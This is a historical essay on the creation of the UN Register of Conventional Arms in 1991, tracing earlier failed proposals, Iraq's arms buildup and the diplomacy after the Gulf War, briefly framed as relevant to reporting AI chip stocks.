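# The founding of the UN Register of Conventional Arms after the 1991 Gulf War

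## What the Register is, and the attempts that failed before it

The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms is a yearly public record of international transfers of major weapons such as tanks, combat aircraft and warships. "Conventional" excludes nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments report to the Register voluntarily. The UN General Assembly created it on 9 December 1991 by resolution 46/36 L, "Transparency in armaments", about nine months after a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. It has operated since 1 January 1992. Governments had proposed versions of it in 1919, 1925, 1965 and 1968, but none took effect. The reasons it succeeded in 1991 bear on whether a shock comparable to the Gulf War could lead governments to report their stocks of AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models.

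Each year the UN asks every member state to report by 31 May how many weapons it exported and imported in the previous calendar year. The government fills in a standard form, called a return, with the number of items in each of seven weapon categories (and now small arms) and the country they came from or went to. A government with nothing to report can submit a nil return. In *Developing the UN Register*, Chalmers and Greene (1997) give the example of Hungary's return for 1996, which listed 100 tanks imported from Belarus and included their model, T-72M1, an optional detail. Belarus should have listed the same 100 tanks as exports to Hungary, but it reported none for that year or any earlier one.

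Belarus had no obligation to explain the gap, or to send a form at all. The Register rests on a resolution of the General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote. Assembly resolutions are recommendations, except on the UN's internal business, such as its budget. According to the UN's verbatim record, a Mexican delegate complained in December 1965 that the Assembly could not enforce its recommendations as the Security Council could its decisions, and that it often passed texts everyone knew to be scarcely viable, which left only "a moral sanction that remains ineffective". The Council, by contrast, imposed an arms embargo on South Africa in 1977 that was mandatory for every member. Drafts on armaments normally reach the Assembly through its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security and includes all member states. The committee debates a draft, then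 either votes to recommend it to the full Assembly or drops it.

A transfer, in the language of the Register, is an export or import of weapons between states, whether the recipient pays cash, buys on credit, barters or gets the weapons as a gift. The United Nations' *Study on ways and means of promoting transparency in international transfers* (1991), in which a group of government experts recommended the Register a few months before the General Assembly created it, held that control of the equipment must pass to a recipient outside the supplier state. A government that ships tanks to its own troops abroad has therefore not made a transfer. A foreign garrison that acquires guns from its host country has received one, even though the guns never left that country. The panel that wrote the Register's working rules in 1992 added that title to the weapons must pass along with control. *Arms Watch*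 (Laurance, Wezeman and Wulf 1993), an assessment of the Register's first year, quotes this second condition from the panel's report.

The UN requests figures on arms transfers but only invites figures, as "background information", on holdings and procurement through national production. Holdings are the weapons already in a state's armed forces, whatever their origin, and procurement through national production means the weapons a state buys from its own industry. A country that builds its own tanks can therefore double its tank force without an entry under exports or imports.

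Diplomats class the Register as a confidence-building measure, a step such as sharing information that should reduce mistrust between states without limiting their forces. The United Nations study distinguishes openness, a government's general policy of making military information public, from transparency, the systematic provision of information on particular military activities under a formal or informal international arrangement. The experts thought transparency feasible only where the participating countries find that it serves their own security interests. That condition explains much of what went wrong with the attempts made between 1919 and 1978.

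### The League of Nations years

Apart from the law of neutrality, the first international measure on arms transfers was part of the campaign against the slave trade. The Brussels Act of 1890 banned bringing any arms except flintlock guns and gunpowder into Africa between 20 degrees north and 22 degrees south. After the First World War the aim became much wider, because many people believed that regulating the arms trade would help keep the peace. The Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, gave the League "general supervision" of the trade in arms with countries where the common interest required control.

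The St Germain Convention of 1919 was the first attempt to turn that article into obligations. It included an early form of register, in which a central office of the League was to collect and publish copies of all export licences. Twenty-three states signed, but the arms-producing countries had decided to ratify together or not at all, presumably because none wanted to lose customers to a rival outside the treaty. The United States neither joined the League nor ratified, so the others were free to stay out as well, and the convention never entered into force.

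In 1920 the League appointed a commission to revise the convention so that every producer could accept it. Its most durable results were two series of yearbooks. From 1924 to 1938 the League published the *Armaments Yearbook*, fifteen volumes that summarised the peacetime strength and equipment of armed forces, which in 1991 would be called data on holdings. Some editions also included data on production and transfers. The *Statistical Yearbook*, published from 1925 to 1938, dealt with the arms trade itself. Its first volume covered 23 countries and its last covered 60, together with 64 colonies, protectorates and mandated territories.

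The *Statistical Yearbook* succeeded in its coverage but revealed very little about military strength. It gave the money value of arms imports and exports, drawn from national trade statistics, but governments classified and valued arms differently and followed different practices in naming the countries of origin and destination. The United Nations study judges the figures approximate, incomplete and generally not comparable. The customs headings behind them also had almost no place for heavy artillery, tanks, warships and military aircraft. A general staff could learn from the yearbook that a neighbour had spent more on foreign arms, but not whether it had bought rifles or weapons it might use to invade. The Register created by the 1991 resolution would instead count items and leave out their price. The yearbook series ended as the Second World War approached, and Laurance and colleagues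 note that nobody collected official statistics on arms transfers on a global scale again until the Register's first returns.

The League meanwhile tried a second time for a treaty, at a conference on the arms trade in Geneva in May 1925. The draft treaty aimed mainly to stop illicit trade through export licences and published statistics, and it left legitimate sales alone. It sorted arms into five groups. Weapons made solely for war would need a licence from both the exporting and the importing government, and those with civilian uses would need one only from the exporting government. Governments would publish details of the warships they transferred or built for another state, and the numbers of aircraft and aircraft engines exported. Powder, explosives and the remaining arms would move freely, except into "special zones" in Africa and the Middle East.

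The draft was controversial because it required publicity for arms transfers but not for arms production. A state without an arms industry would have its purchases made public, while a state with one could arm itself unobserved. Importing countries would make the same complaint in 1991. Delegates signed a convention in June 1925, but it never received the ratifications it needed, and the United Nations study records the outcome simply as a failure to reach agreement. The conference is better known for producing the Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 against the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons.

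In response to the complaint, a special committee of the League produced a new draft in 1929 that provided for publishing information on arms production as well as transfers. The World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in 1932, took it up. By April 1935 a committee of the conference had reported unanimous agreement that effective control of both was essential. Its members still disagreed about what governments should publish and what should be controlled, and rearmament then ended the discussion. The neglect of production therefore does not fully explain why the interwar proposals failed, since states did not adopt the 1929 draft, which covered it.

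### Drafts in the General Assembly, 1965 to 1978

After 1945 governments made much less effort in this direction. The United Nations study gives two reasons for the loss of urgency. Governments had largely taken control of arms transfers, whereas earlier campaigners had worried about private dealers, and the transfers had become a major element of formal and informal alliances. Newly independent states were also building armies and wanted weapons. The agreements that were made covered particular regions. In 1950 Britain, France and the United States pledged to send Israel and the Arab states only the arms they needed for internal security, legitimate self-defence and the defence of the area as a whole. The pledge lapsed with the Suez conflict of 1956.

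Malta, independent only since 1964, brought the idea of publicizing arms transfers to the UN in a one-page draft resolution dated 30 November 1965 (United Nations, *Question of general and complete disarmament*, 1965). The draft would have invited the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, then the negotiating body in Geneva, to consider transfers of arms between states, "by way of trade or otherwise", and to propose a system for publicizing them through the United Nations. The First Committee rejected it by 19 votes to 18, with 39 abstentions. More than half of the participating states abstained, and a voluntary disclosure system with so little active support would have had few contributors.

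Two years later, according to the UN record, a delegate in the Assembly recalled Malta's draft and argued that recent events had shown the dangers of the trade in sophisticated conventional weapons. He wanted a fair system "to publicize, and thus indirectly to control, the transfer of armaments among States". The Register would later rest on the same theory, that publicity can help control arms transfers without states having to agree on limits.

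In 1968 Denmark, with Iceland, Malta and Norway, proposed a bolder scheme than Malta's earlier one, though their draft only sought governments' opinions. According to the First Committee's report, *Question of general and complete disarmament* (United Nations, 1968), the draft asked the Secretary-General to find out whether governments would accept an obligation to register with him all imports and exports of conventional arms, ammunition and implements of war, and whether they would authorise him to publish information on transfers at regular intervals. Denmark's representative told the Assembly, according to the UN record, that his predecessor had recommended an international agreement on the arms trade the year before.

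On 5 December 1968 Denmark's representative told the First Committee that he would not press the draft to a vote, on the understanding that another resolution covered the matter. That resolution, which the Committee adopted by 109 votes to none with 4 abstentions, asked the Geneva negotiators to resume their work and referred to them all the Committee's papers and records on disarmament. The first UN draft to propose a register by name therefore went to Geneva only as one of those papers. The UN's report gives only the procedural reason for Denmark's decision, but Denmark probably lacked the votes. The Committee was willing to commission information on other weapons, and five days later it voted 112 to none, with one abstention, to request an expert report on chemical and bacteriological weapons.

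Outside the UN, suppliers and recipients each said what the other would have to do. In 1969 the parliamentary assembly of the Western European Union, a defence organisation of West European states, recommended that member states stop exporting major arms likely to increase the risk of war. The Union's council of governments replied that an effective agreement would need all the major suppliers, and that the attitude of recipients would matter too. In 1974 eight Latin American states undertook in the Declaration of Ayacucho to create the conditions for limiting armaments, and in 1978 they were still exploring whether an agreement on conventional weapons was possible.

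In 1976, thirteen countries went back to the General Assembly with an even smaller request. They proposed that the Secretary-General carry out a factual study of international arms transfers and that member states send him their views. An amendment extended the study to arms production, which met the objection of 1925, but reactions were mixed. Most states voted to adjourn the debate, which ended the proposal without a vote on its merits.

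A bargain between the United States and the Soviet Union would have made a universal agreement much less necessary, since Laurance and colleagues estimate that the two exported 80 to 90 per cent of the arms trade by value during the cold war. The two countries held four rounds of talks on conventional arms transfers in 1977 and 1978, but the talks broke down. The United Nations study attributes this to differences on "a number of issues", while Laurance and colleagues, who date the talks to 1978–79, mention the difficulty of agreeing which items to control. They add that the talks aimed to stop sales before delivery, so the two sides had to agree in advance on which sales were dangerous. They contrast this with the Register, which records deliveries already made and so requires no such agreement, and which can accept that buying arms abroad is legal.

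Many states raised the arms trade at the General Assembly's first special session on disarmament in 1978. Delegates suggested a UN study, a register of transfers, and controls on illicit trade. The International Peace Research Association, a body of scholars, recommended that the UN publish an annual global register. The session's Final Document went much less far. Two of its paragraphs dealt specifically with transfers, one calling for negotiations on limiting them and the other for consultations between the major suppliers and recipients. The consultations were to follow the principle of "undiminished security", with due regard for the need of all states to protect themselves and for the right of peoples under colonial rule to self-determination. The document named no body to convene them and set no date. The Assembly did not order its first study devoted to arms transfers until December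 1988.

### Who counted the arms trade in 1990

States would not publish a common record, so others compiled their own. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which the Swedish Parliament mainly finances, printed its first Arms Trade Register in its yearbook for 1968/69. SIPRI described it as listing all the transactions with third world countries that it could find for 1968, alongside estimates of the value of major weapons exported to those countries since 1950. SIPRI worked from public sources. The other regular publisher was the US government, whose Arms Control and Disarmament Agency issued *World Military Expenditures and Arms Transfers* every year.

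SIPRI and the US agency counted different things. SIPRI followed aircraft, armour and artillery, guidance and radar systems, missiles and warships, and left out small arms, guns below 100 mm calibre, ammunition, services and components. The US agency included small arms. They also valued deals differently, so their totals for the same year were not comparable. The difference in units mattered more to anyone judging a military threat. Laurance and colleagues maintain that only SIPRI published figures that were both timely and relevant, meaning numbers of weapons of a named type and model for the year just past. They were writing for SIPRI, and one of them had led its arms transfers project, so they had an interest in praising it, but that does not affect the point about units.

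The American series put world arms transfers, in constant 1988 dollars, at about $14 billion a year in the early 1960s, slightly below $60 billion in 1984 and about $50 billion in 1988. The United Nations study attributes part of the increase to higher prices, since weapons of the 1980s cost far more than their 1960s counterparts and were far more capable. It notes that a count of tanks, guns and aircraft would have shown a smaller rise. It put the Middle East's share in the late 1980s at about a third of the world total. The experts had no official figures for comparison. They printed the two outside sources to illustrate general trends, adding that not every member of the group necessarily endorsed them.

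## How Iraq armed itself before 1990, and who knew

By 1990 published counts of the arms trade had placed Iraq among the world's largest importers for years, which fits poorly with a common explanation of why the Register exists. *The Inadequacies of the UN Arms Register*, a commentary from the Indian defence institute IDSA, repeats that explanation, saying that after the Gulf War the US-led camp widely believed "something must be done" to prevent another buildup like Iraq's. The experts who recommended the Register thought publicity would help because they blamed some excessive buildups on a lack of information about what states were acquiring, as the Secretary-General noted in his foreword to the United Nations study. Publishing Iraq's deliveries in the 1980s would have been a sensible remedy if other governments did not know what it was buying, but if they did, the case for the Register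 needs some other basis.

Before 1990, Iraq imported complete weapons, bought technology and machine tools for its own arms industry, and obtained goods through covert routes that hid the buyer or the purpose. Outsiders knew a great deal about the imported weapons and much less about the technology purchases and covert deals.

### Complete weapons

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, and the war lasted until August 1988. Iraq's military spending rose from 6.9 per cent of gross domestic product in 1979 to 29.1 per cent in 1984, according to SIPRI estimates in *Arming Saddam* (1991), a briefing by the British Campaign Against Arms Trade. Britain spent about 5 per cent in the same period.

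Grimmett (1990), in *Trends in Conventional Arms Transfers to the Third World by Major Supplier*, valued the arms Iraq received from 1982 to 1989 at $45.7 billion. Grimmett was an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, which prepares background reports for the US Congress. Among Third World countries, only Saudi Arabia received more ($46.7 billion), and the two together received nearly a third of all deliveries. His percentages imply that Iran, Iraq's enemy, received about $15 billion, a third as much as Iraq. These figures are estimated selling prices and include spare parts, construction, training and other services as well as weapons.

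SIPRI counts only major weapons and measures deliveries in trend values. It gives each type of weapon a fixed value, based on what it costs to produce or on a comparison with similar weapons, and multiplies that value by the number delivered. A tank counts the same whether the recipient pays full price, gets a discount or receives it as a gift. The values show the volume of major weapons delivered and whether it was rising or falling, but they are not comparable with defence budgets or export bills.

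Iraq was the world's largest arms importer in 1984–88, according to a table in Adams's *Engines of War* (1990). The table probably comes from SIPRI's 1989 yearbook, whose list of leading importers covers the same years. It puts Iraq's imports at $16.0 billion in 1985 prices, about 9 per cent of the world total, ahead of India at $14.3 billion and Saudi Arabia at $9.3 billion. CAAT ranks Iraq first for the first half of the decade and second to India in 1986 and 1987. Grimmett puts Saudi Arabia slightly ahead of Iraq, probably because his totals include construction and services, on which the Saudis spent heavily. On any of these measures, Iraq, a country of 18 million people, was buying arms on the scale of India.

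The Soviet Union supplied 47 per cent of Iraq's major weapons during the war with Iran and France 28 per cent, according to SIPRI's 1989 yearbook, as cited by CAAT. Grimmett gives the Soviet Union a similar share of deliveries, 48.3 per cent, but puts all of non-communist Europe at only 17.6 per cent, China at 9.1 per cent and the other communist countries at 13.4 per cent. The French share is probably larger in SIPRI's figures because France sold Iraq expensive aircraft and missiles, which SIPRI counts, while many other countries sold ammunition and spare parts, which SIPRI does not count.

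The Soviet Union sent Iraq tanks, artillery, helicopters, missiles and MiG fighters. France sold it Mirage fighters, missile-armed helicopters and Roland air-defence missiles. In 1983 France also leased Iraq five Super Etendard aircraft with Exocet anti-ship missiles, which improved Iraq's ability to attack oil tankers in the Gulf. By August 1990 Iraq had, by the usual Western estimates, about 5,500 tanks, some 3,500 artillery pieces and close to 700 combat aircraft. These totals are rough, because outsiders had to guess how much equipment Iraq had lost in its war with Iran and how much it had captured.

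Most of this equipment arrived early. Grimmett puts deliveries at $27.7 billion for 1982–85 and $18 billion for 1986–89. In 1989, the last full year before the invasion of Kuwait, Iraq received a little over $1.9 billion, just over a quarter of its yearly average in 1982–85. A public record of the previous year's deliveries, published in the spring of 1990, would therefore have shown Iraq importing far less than before. The army that invaded Kuwait had been equipped through a decade of purchases, so a reader would have had to add up the yearly returns and subtract battle losses to see its size.

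### Credit, oil and the sellers' motives

Iraq could not pay for all these arms as it bought them, because by 1983 its oil revenue was falling while its war spending rose. SIPRI's 1984 fact sheet *The Iraq-Iran War and the Arms Trade* put French arms sales to Iraq since 1980 at about $5 billion, mostly on credit and partly in exchange for oil. Iraq took 40 per cent of French arms exports in 1982–83. The same fact sheet lists Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as giving Iraq financial support, so Kuwait helped to fund the Iraqi army before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990.

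Iraq's debts gave its lenders a reason to keep lending. The US Library of Congress's country study of Iraq describes barter agreements in which creditors took oil to reduce Iraq's debt, which also secured outlets for Iraqi oil in a weak market. According to newspaper reports that CAAT collected, Iraq owed French arms companies £2.16 billion by 1990. The French government was due to sign a credit deal covering the debt on 2 August, the day Iraqi troops crossed into Kuwait.

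British credit to Iraq was for civilian goods. Britain guaranteed a £250 million bank loan in 1983, and the bank's agreement with Iraq excluded military equipment for the war with Iran. The Campaign Against Arms Trade objected that such loans could still free Iraqi money for weapons, which is plausible but hard to measure. The credit on offer nearly doubled after the ceasefire, from £175 million for 1988 to £340 million for 1989. Britain then cut it to £250 million for 1990 because Iraq had fallen behind on its payments, not because of Iraq's weapons purchases.

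Klare (1996) argues that Cold War rivalry led the superpowers to concentrate arms supplies on a few pivotal states, including Iraq. This explains the Soviet link with Baghdad better than it explains the 1980s, when both blocs were supplying Iraq's army. SIPRI thought that neither Washington nor Moscow wanted to commit itself too deeply to one side, because both Iran and Iraq would have to rebuild after the war and would need a patron. MERIP's *Arms Merchants in the Gulf War* (1984), an article in a magazine on Middle East politics, drew the same conclusion from SIPRI's data and noted that both superpowers had armed both sides, directly or through allies.

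Money was a common motive. Grimmett judged that the large West European exporters usually decided on economic grounds, and that the Soviet Union and China both wanted hard currency. China sold to both sides in the Iran-Iraq War, and the two countries accounted for almost 55 per cent of its arms agreements with the Third World from 1982 to 1989. France also had a strategic motive, according to SIPRI, which read the lease of Super Etendard jets to Iraq as a sign that Paris feared an Iraqi defeat. In Britain, many people in government, business and the press regarded Iraq as a counterweight to revolutionary Iran. In December 1989 a trade minister, Lord Trefgarne, defended British credits to Iraq by reminding the House of Lords that Iraq's oil reserves were second only to Saudi Arabia's.

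No single government could have stopped the buildup by refusing to sell, because so many others were willing to. The Soviet Union halted its deliveries in November 1980 and resumed them only after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in June 1981, but Iraq found other suppliers. SIPRI counted three countries arming Iraq before the war with Iran and eighteen by the end of 1983.

### Machine tools and the Matrix Churchill case

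The Soviet embargo also encouraged Saddam Hussein to build weapons at home, as CAAT points out. An arms factory needs machine tools, which cut and shape metal, and the same computer-controlled lathe can make parts for a car engine or the casing of an artillery shell. Officials call such goods dual-use. A country that imports lathes to make its own shells no longer needs to buy shells abroad, so its arms imports fall.

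Britain had rules that ought to have covered these sales. In October 1985 the foreign secretary, Sir Geoffrey Howe, told Parliament that Britain would sell no lethal equipment to Iran or Iraq, and would refuse new orders for defence equipment that would significantly enhance either side's ability to prolong the conflict. The distinction between lethal and other equipment was weak from the start. The head of the government's arms sales office said in 1986 that there was no such thing as a non-lethal weapon.

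Matrix Churchill, a Coventry machine-tool maker that the Iraqi government had bought, exported machines that Iraq used to make weapons. British officials licensed the exports. Customs later prosecuted three of the company's executives for misleading the government about the purpose of the machines. The defence replied that the government had known the purpose all along. The managing director, Paul Henderson, had been passing information about Iraq to British intelligence.

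Ministers signed certificates asking the court to withhold official documents in the public interest, but the judge ordered most of the documents disclosed. Alan Clark, a former trade minister, then admitted in the witness box that he had known the machines could make shells. Oxford University Press' *The Scott Report* recounts that the trial collapsed after that admission. The Attorney General announced an inquiry under the judge Sir Richard Scott on 10 November 1992, according to The National Archives, and Scott reported in February 1996.

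Scott found that officials had licensed no ammunition, guns, tanks, bombs or mines for Iraq, as quoted in the government's statement on his report in Hansard (1996), the record of parliamentary debates. His findings on machine tools were less favourable to the government. MEED's *How the UK Backed Saddam*, a business magazine's account of the report, says that ministers never formally changed Howe's rules, but that junior ministers agreed to read them more liberally between August 1988 and July 1990. They then allowed exports of machine tools that they had previously blocked, and did not tell Parliament. Howe told the inquiry that a more flexible approach could look "very cynical" so soon after Britain had expressed outrage at Iraq's treatment of the Kurds.

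In April 1990, with the looser reading already in force, the Foreign Office minister William Waldegrave told the Commons that the 1985 guidelines still governed these exports and that ministers applied them in the light of the ceasefire. This was true but told MPs very little. HM Treasury's *Scott Clears Waldegrave of Intent to Mislead* (1996), a press release from the department where he later served, quotes Scott's view that Waldegrave had not meant to mislead anyone. In it, Waldegrave says Scott believed he would have stopped the machine tools if certain intelligence reports had reached him. By this account, one part of the British government knew what the machines were for while a minister responsible for the policy did not. Hansard records the MP Peter Hain telling the Commons in March 1996 that the Ministry of Defence had held documents that would have ended the prosecution, and that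 neither side at the trial had seen them.

The Register would have shown none of this, because its categories cover finished weapons such as tanks, artillery and combat aircraft, not lathes. Britain did sell Iraq some military equipment, including, according to CAAT, 300 military Land Rovers and a large quantity of radar in 1985, but these fall outside the categories too. If Scott was right about the licences, Britain could have filed accurate returns every year of the decade without any entries for Iraq.

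The 1991 United Nations expert study states that technical knowledge, services for producing arms, and factories built by foreign contractors can matter as much as the arms themselves. But it describes dual-use equipment as a contentious problem and leaves the definition open. SIPRI had set its own limits years earlier, and its fact sheet expressly excludes dual-use technology and industrial assistance, so the best public source on Iraq's imports also left out this trade.

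### Covert supplies

Some complete weapons also reached Iraq by routes that concealed them. The 1984 SIPRI fact sheet records 155-mm howitzers sent from Austria through Jordan. Egypt passed on weapons from many original suppliers, and its exports to Iraq reportedly came to $1 billion in 1982 alone. Iraq also sold captured Iranian tanks, howitzers and mortars to a private dealer, who sold them back to Iran.

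By 1987 SIPRI had counted 26 countries from which arms had gone to both sides in the Iran-Iraq War, and another four that had supplied only Iraq. Many of the sales were made without the knowledge or support of the governments concerned, according to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *26 Countries Selling Arms to Both Sides in Gulf War* (1987). SIPRI warned that policy-makers were losing control of the trade to businessmen.

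In other cases the goods carried a false description. In April 1990, four months before the invasion, British customs officers seized large steel tubes that a British firm had made for Iraq. The paperwork described them as pipes for the petrochemical industry, but they were barrel sections for a giant gun. *Report of the Inquiry into the Export of Defence Equipment* (Scott, 1996) devotes one part to this "supergun" and another to the diversion of goods to Iraq through other countries.

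A register of transfers depends on governments reporting what they know, so it is weak against this kind of trade. A government cannot report a sale it has not discovered, and it will not report one it has agreed to hide. Austria could also have reported exporting the howitzers to Jordan, and Jordan could have reported importing them from Austria. The two reports would have matched, and anyone comparing them would have counted the transfer as confirmed. Only another report from Jordan, listing an export to Iraq, would have revealed where the guns went.

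### What was known before the invasion

The public record on complete weapons was extensive before August 1990. Grimmett's unclassified report, published on 19 June, six weeks before the invasion, gave Congress Iraq's total deliveries, its rank among importers and the shares of its main groups of suppliers. SIPRI's yearbook (1989) included a register of the previous year's arms deals, a section on the trade with Iraq and Iran, and a list of UN investigations into the use of chemical weapons in their war. A chapter on ballistic missile programmes in the Third World covered Iraq's, so some of Iraq's efforts to make its own weapons were also public.

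Governments knew more about Iraq's arms purchases than they published. Each supplier knew exactly what it had delivered. *Iran Iraq Buying Weapons*, a wartime CIA assessment that has since been declassified, described Moscow as Iraq's main supplier again after a short Soviet embargo. It named France as the leading Western European source of modern equipment, and Brazil, Egypt and South Korea as countries profiting from Iraq's needs.

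SIPRI reported in 1984 that the six Arab monarchies of the Gulf, including Kuwait, had all bought major warships, fighters, tanks or missiles since late 1980. It attributed part of this to the Iran–Iraq War and named an Iraqi attack on tankers as the main threat those states then saw. By 1990 these states had been reacting to the danger from Iraq for most of a decade, and some had also helped to finance its government.

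The disclosures after August 1990 were mostly about factories, technology and disguised purchases. The trial in 1992 and the inquiry made public the liberal reading of the British guidelines. In 1991, international inspectors in Iraq uncovered a nuclear programme far larger than Western governments had believed. Secrecy therefore did matter to the buildup, but mainly in dealings that a register of weapons transfers would have left out.

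The information on complete weapons was still imperfect. SIPRI warned in 1984 that its own table underestimated the complexity of the wartime trade. The Register's first returns suggest how much SIPRI may have missed. For 1992, governments reported 1,676 large artillery pieces to SIPRI's 564, and 1,625 armoured combat vehicles to SIPRI's 618. Laurance and colleagues, who made the comparison, list a shipment of Chinese artillery to Iran among the previously unknown transfers. For combat aircraft, SIPRI had the higher number, 447 to 270. Similar returns in the 1980s would probably have improved the public count of Iraq's artillery and armoured vehicles, but added little on its air force.

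The improvement would have depended almost entirely on the sellers. Libya, Egypt and Israel were the only Middle Eastern states to send returns for 1992, and Iraq would have been unlikely to report its imports while at war. The exporters who reported for 1992 accounted for 98 per cent of the value of the trade, but few of them were then supplying a country at war. France, the Soviet Union and China would have had to publish their deliveries to Iraq during the war, a much harder test of a voluntary system.

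A more modest argument against secrecy is that it makes discussions of security easier to stall. Adam Daniel Rotfeld, SIPRI's director, wrote in his foreword to Laurance and colleagues that a government wishing to stall such a discussion can simply dispute the figures. Official returns would make that harder. Before 1990, however, the argument over Iraq was rarely about the figures. The governments best placed to object were selling to Iraq, lending to it or relying on it to hold back Iran, and a more exact count of its tanks would not have changed those interests. In the summer of 1990, they misjudged what Saddam Hussein intended to do with the tanks.

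In January 1991, days after the coalition began bombing Iraq, Sweden's disarmament ambassador, Maj Britt Theorin, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that four-fifths of Iraq's weapons had come from China, France and the Soviet Union. All three were permanent members of the Security Council, and she said Iraq was now turning the weapons against its suppliers. Her figure fits SIPRI's shares, which put the Soviet Union and France together at three-quarters. She concluded that governments had to limit the arms trade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Nations Called Source of 80% of Iraq's Arms* (1991).

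## From the invasion of Kuwait to a draft resolution

In January 1991, the month of Theorin's speech, the government experts who wrote the United Nations study were meeting in New York for the third of their four sessions. Iraq had invaded Kuwait just after the second. In 1990 their chairman had thought a UN register would be hard to establish, but in July 1991 the group unanimously recommended one. By the middle of that month, the leaders of the main Western powers and Japan had endorsed the idea. Several of these leaders also announced plans to limit arms sales directly, but those plans made much less progress.

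### The study ordered in 1988

Colombia and Italy each introduced a draft resolution on arms transfers in the First Committee on 7 November 1988. On 18 November Colombia submitted a single text combining the two, and the Assembly adopted it on 7 December as resolution 43/75 I. The text, reprinted in the United Nations study, does not contain the word "register". The Assembly asked governments to consider tighter national control over the production and transport of arms, ways of not acquiring more arms than legitimate security required, and more openness about transfers. It also expressed concern about illicit trafficking, an urgent matter for Colombia, whose government was fighting guerrillas and drug cartels. The Secretary-General had to collect governments' views for the Assembly's session in autumn 1989 before appointing experts, so the group did not meet until January 1990.

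Meanwhile, two European assemblies went further in 1989. In March the European Parliament called for a yearly report on the arms exports of the European Community, the group of twelve countries that later became the European Union. In September the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, an older and larger body, asked its member states to start an open register of arms production as well as trade, with help from SIPRI and the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. Neither assembly could commit a government, but Europeans were again discussing a register almost a year before Iraq invaded Kuwait.

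The UN group had experts from eighteen countries when it finished its work. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took part, but France and China, the other two permanent members of the Security Council, did not. Egypt was the only member from the Middle East. Peru, Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe, which bought most of their weapons abroad, also had experts, so the group could find out early what importers would accept. Most of the experts were diplomats or defence officials, though Canada and Finland sent university teachers.

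Eugenio Plaja, an Italian ambassador, chaired the first two sessions, on 22–26 January and 16–27 July 1990. In a paper for a UN symposium in Florence that year, quoted by Laurance and colleagues, he thought a general UN register might prove "somewhat difficult to establish in the first instance" and advised governments not to overlook smaller measures, such as model reporting methods for a region or a pair of states. Yasushi Akashi, the UN's under-secretary-general for disarmament, was just as doubtful in the same collection of papers, concluding that registering conventional arms had been a "non-starter" at the UN, and the record since 1965 supported both men's doubts.

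The July session ended six days before Iraqi troops entered Kuwait. Plaja died before the report appeared, and Ian McDonald took over as chairman. McDonald headed the secretariat of the arms export organisation in Britain's Ministry of Defence, which helped firms sell weapons abroad. Under him, the group recommended publishing such sales. The third session ran from 21 January to 1 February 1991, while coalition aircraft were bombing Iraq, and the last from 24 June to 5 July.

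In their final report, the experts called on the UN to set up a reporting system "without delay" and a register of transfers "as soon as possible". They wrote that recent events in the Gulf had shown dramatically what arms buildups could lead to, and had prompted more proposals for restraint. They also thought that better East-West relations and the settlement of several regional conflicts made it a good time for a more careful approach to arms transfers.

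The experts addressed the difficulty that Plaja had seen by asking for little at the start. A full account of an arms deal would include its price, the final user, the weapons' performance and the training supplied with them, but the experts expected many governments to refuse this for security or commercial reasons. They suggested beginning with the supplier, the recipient, the delivery date, and the type and number of weapons. They modelled this on the UN's standard form for reporting military spending, which about 40 states had agreed to fill in. A voluntary scheme of that kind needed neither an agreement nor a formal commitment. It could start before every country had joined, and the UN could correct its faults as they appeared. The experts left the list of weapons and the other details to be settled at the UN, but they asked for a design that could start quickly and expand later.

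### Luxembourg, Paris and London

According to the John Major Archive's *PMQT Written Answers* (1991), Prime Minister John Major told Parliament on 21 February, three days before the coalition's ground offensive, that Britain was playing a full part in the UN group that was considering a register. On 8 April he proposed one himself at a special European Council meeting of the Community's heads of government in Luxembourg. Three weeks later, in a written answer printed in Hansard (1991), he said its purpose was "to monitor the scale of arms build-up in any one country". He called it a register of arms sales, a narrower term than the experts' "transfers".

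The leaders in Luxembourg had more urgent business, as Kurdish refugees were fleeing the Iraqi army. They agreed on 150 million ecus (the Community's accounting currency) in aid and backed a UN protected zone for minorities inside Iraq. Major's proposal does not appear in the official summary, *The European Council* (1991), in the Bulletin of the European Communities. It probably got little discussion that day and advanced because of the lobbying that followed. The British ambassador to the UN took it up in New York. The John Major Archive shows that within weeks Britain was discussing it with members of the Security Council and with its Community partners, and expected a debate at the next General Assembly.

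Press reports also pushed governments towards openness by listing the firms that had supplied Iraq and the goods they had sold. Laurance and colleagues give this unplanned disclosure much of the credit for the idea of a register, and add that governments then began to publish more about their exports. In their account, transparency seemed the least that governments could do by the spring of 1991. A register also suited governments facing awkward questions about past sales, because it was a visible response that did not require them to cancel any contracts.

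On 28 and 29 June the European Council met again in Luxembourg, and the European Community's twelve members decided to put a joint resolution to the General Assembly. The UN experts were then halfway through their final session. The leaders also adopted a declaration on non-proliferation and arms exports, which the published conclusions of the European Council (1991) cover in one sentence. According to Hansard, a British minister later told the Commons that the declaration included agreed criteria to guide national policies on arms exports. Each government still decided on its own sales, since Article 223 of the Treaty of Rome allowed member states to keep the arms trade outside the common market.

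The experts signed their report on 5 July. On 8 and 9 July, officials from the Security Council's five permanent members met in Paris and backed further work on a register. According to Hansard, Douglas Hogg, a Foreign Office minister, told the Commons on 15 July that President George Bush, President François Mitterrand of France and the Japanese prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, had all endorsed the idea.

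That week the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, held their annual summit in London, which Major chaired. On 16 July they issued the *Declaration on Conventional Arms Transfers and NBC Non-proliferation* (1991). They began it by saying that the Gulf crisis had shown the danger of excessive holdings of conventional weapons, and added that suppliers and recipients shared the responsibility for preventing a repetition. Explaining the declaration to reporters the same day, Hurd said in *Press Conference Given by the Foreign Secretary, Mr. Douglas Hurd* (1991) that Saddam Hussein should not have been able to collect twice as many tanks as Britain and France combined.

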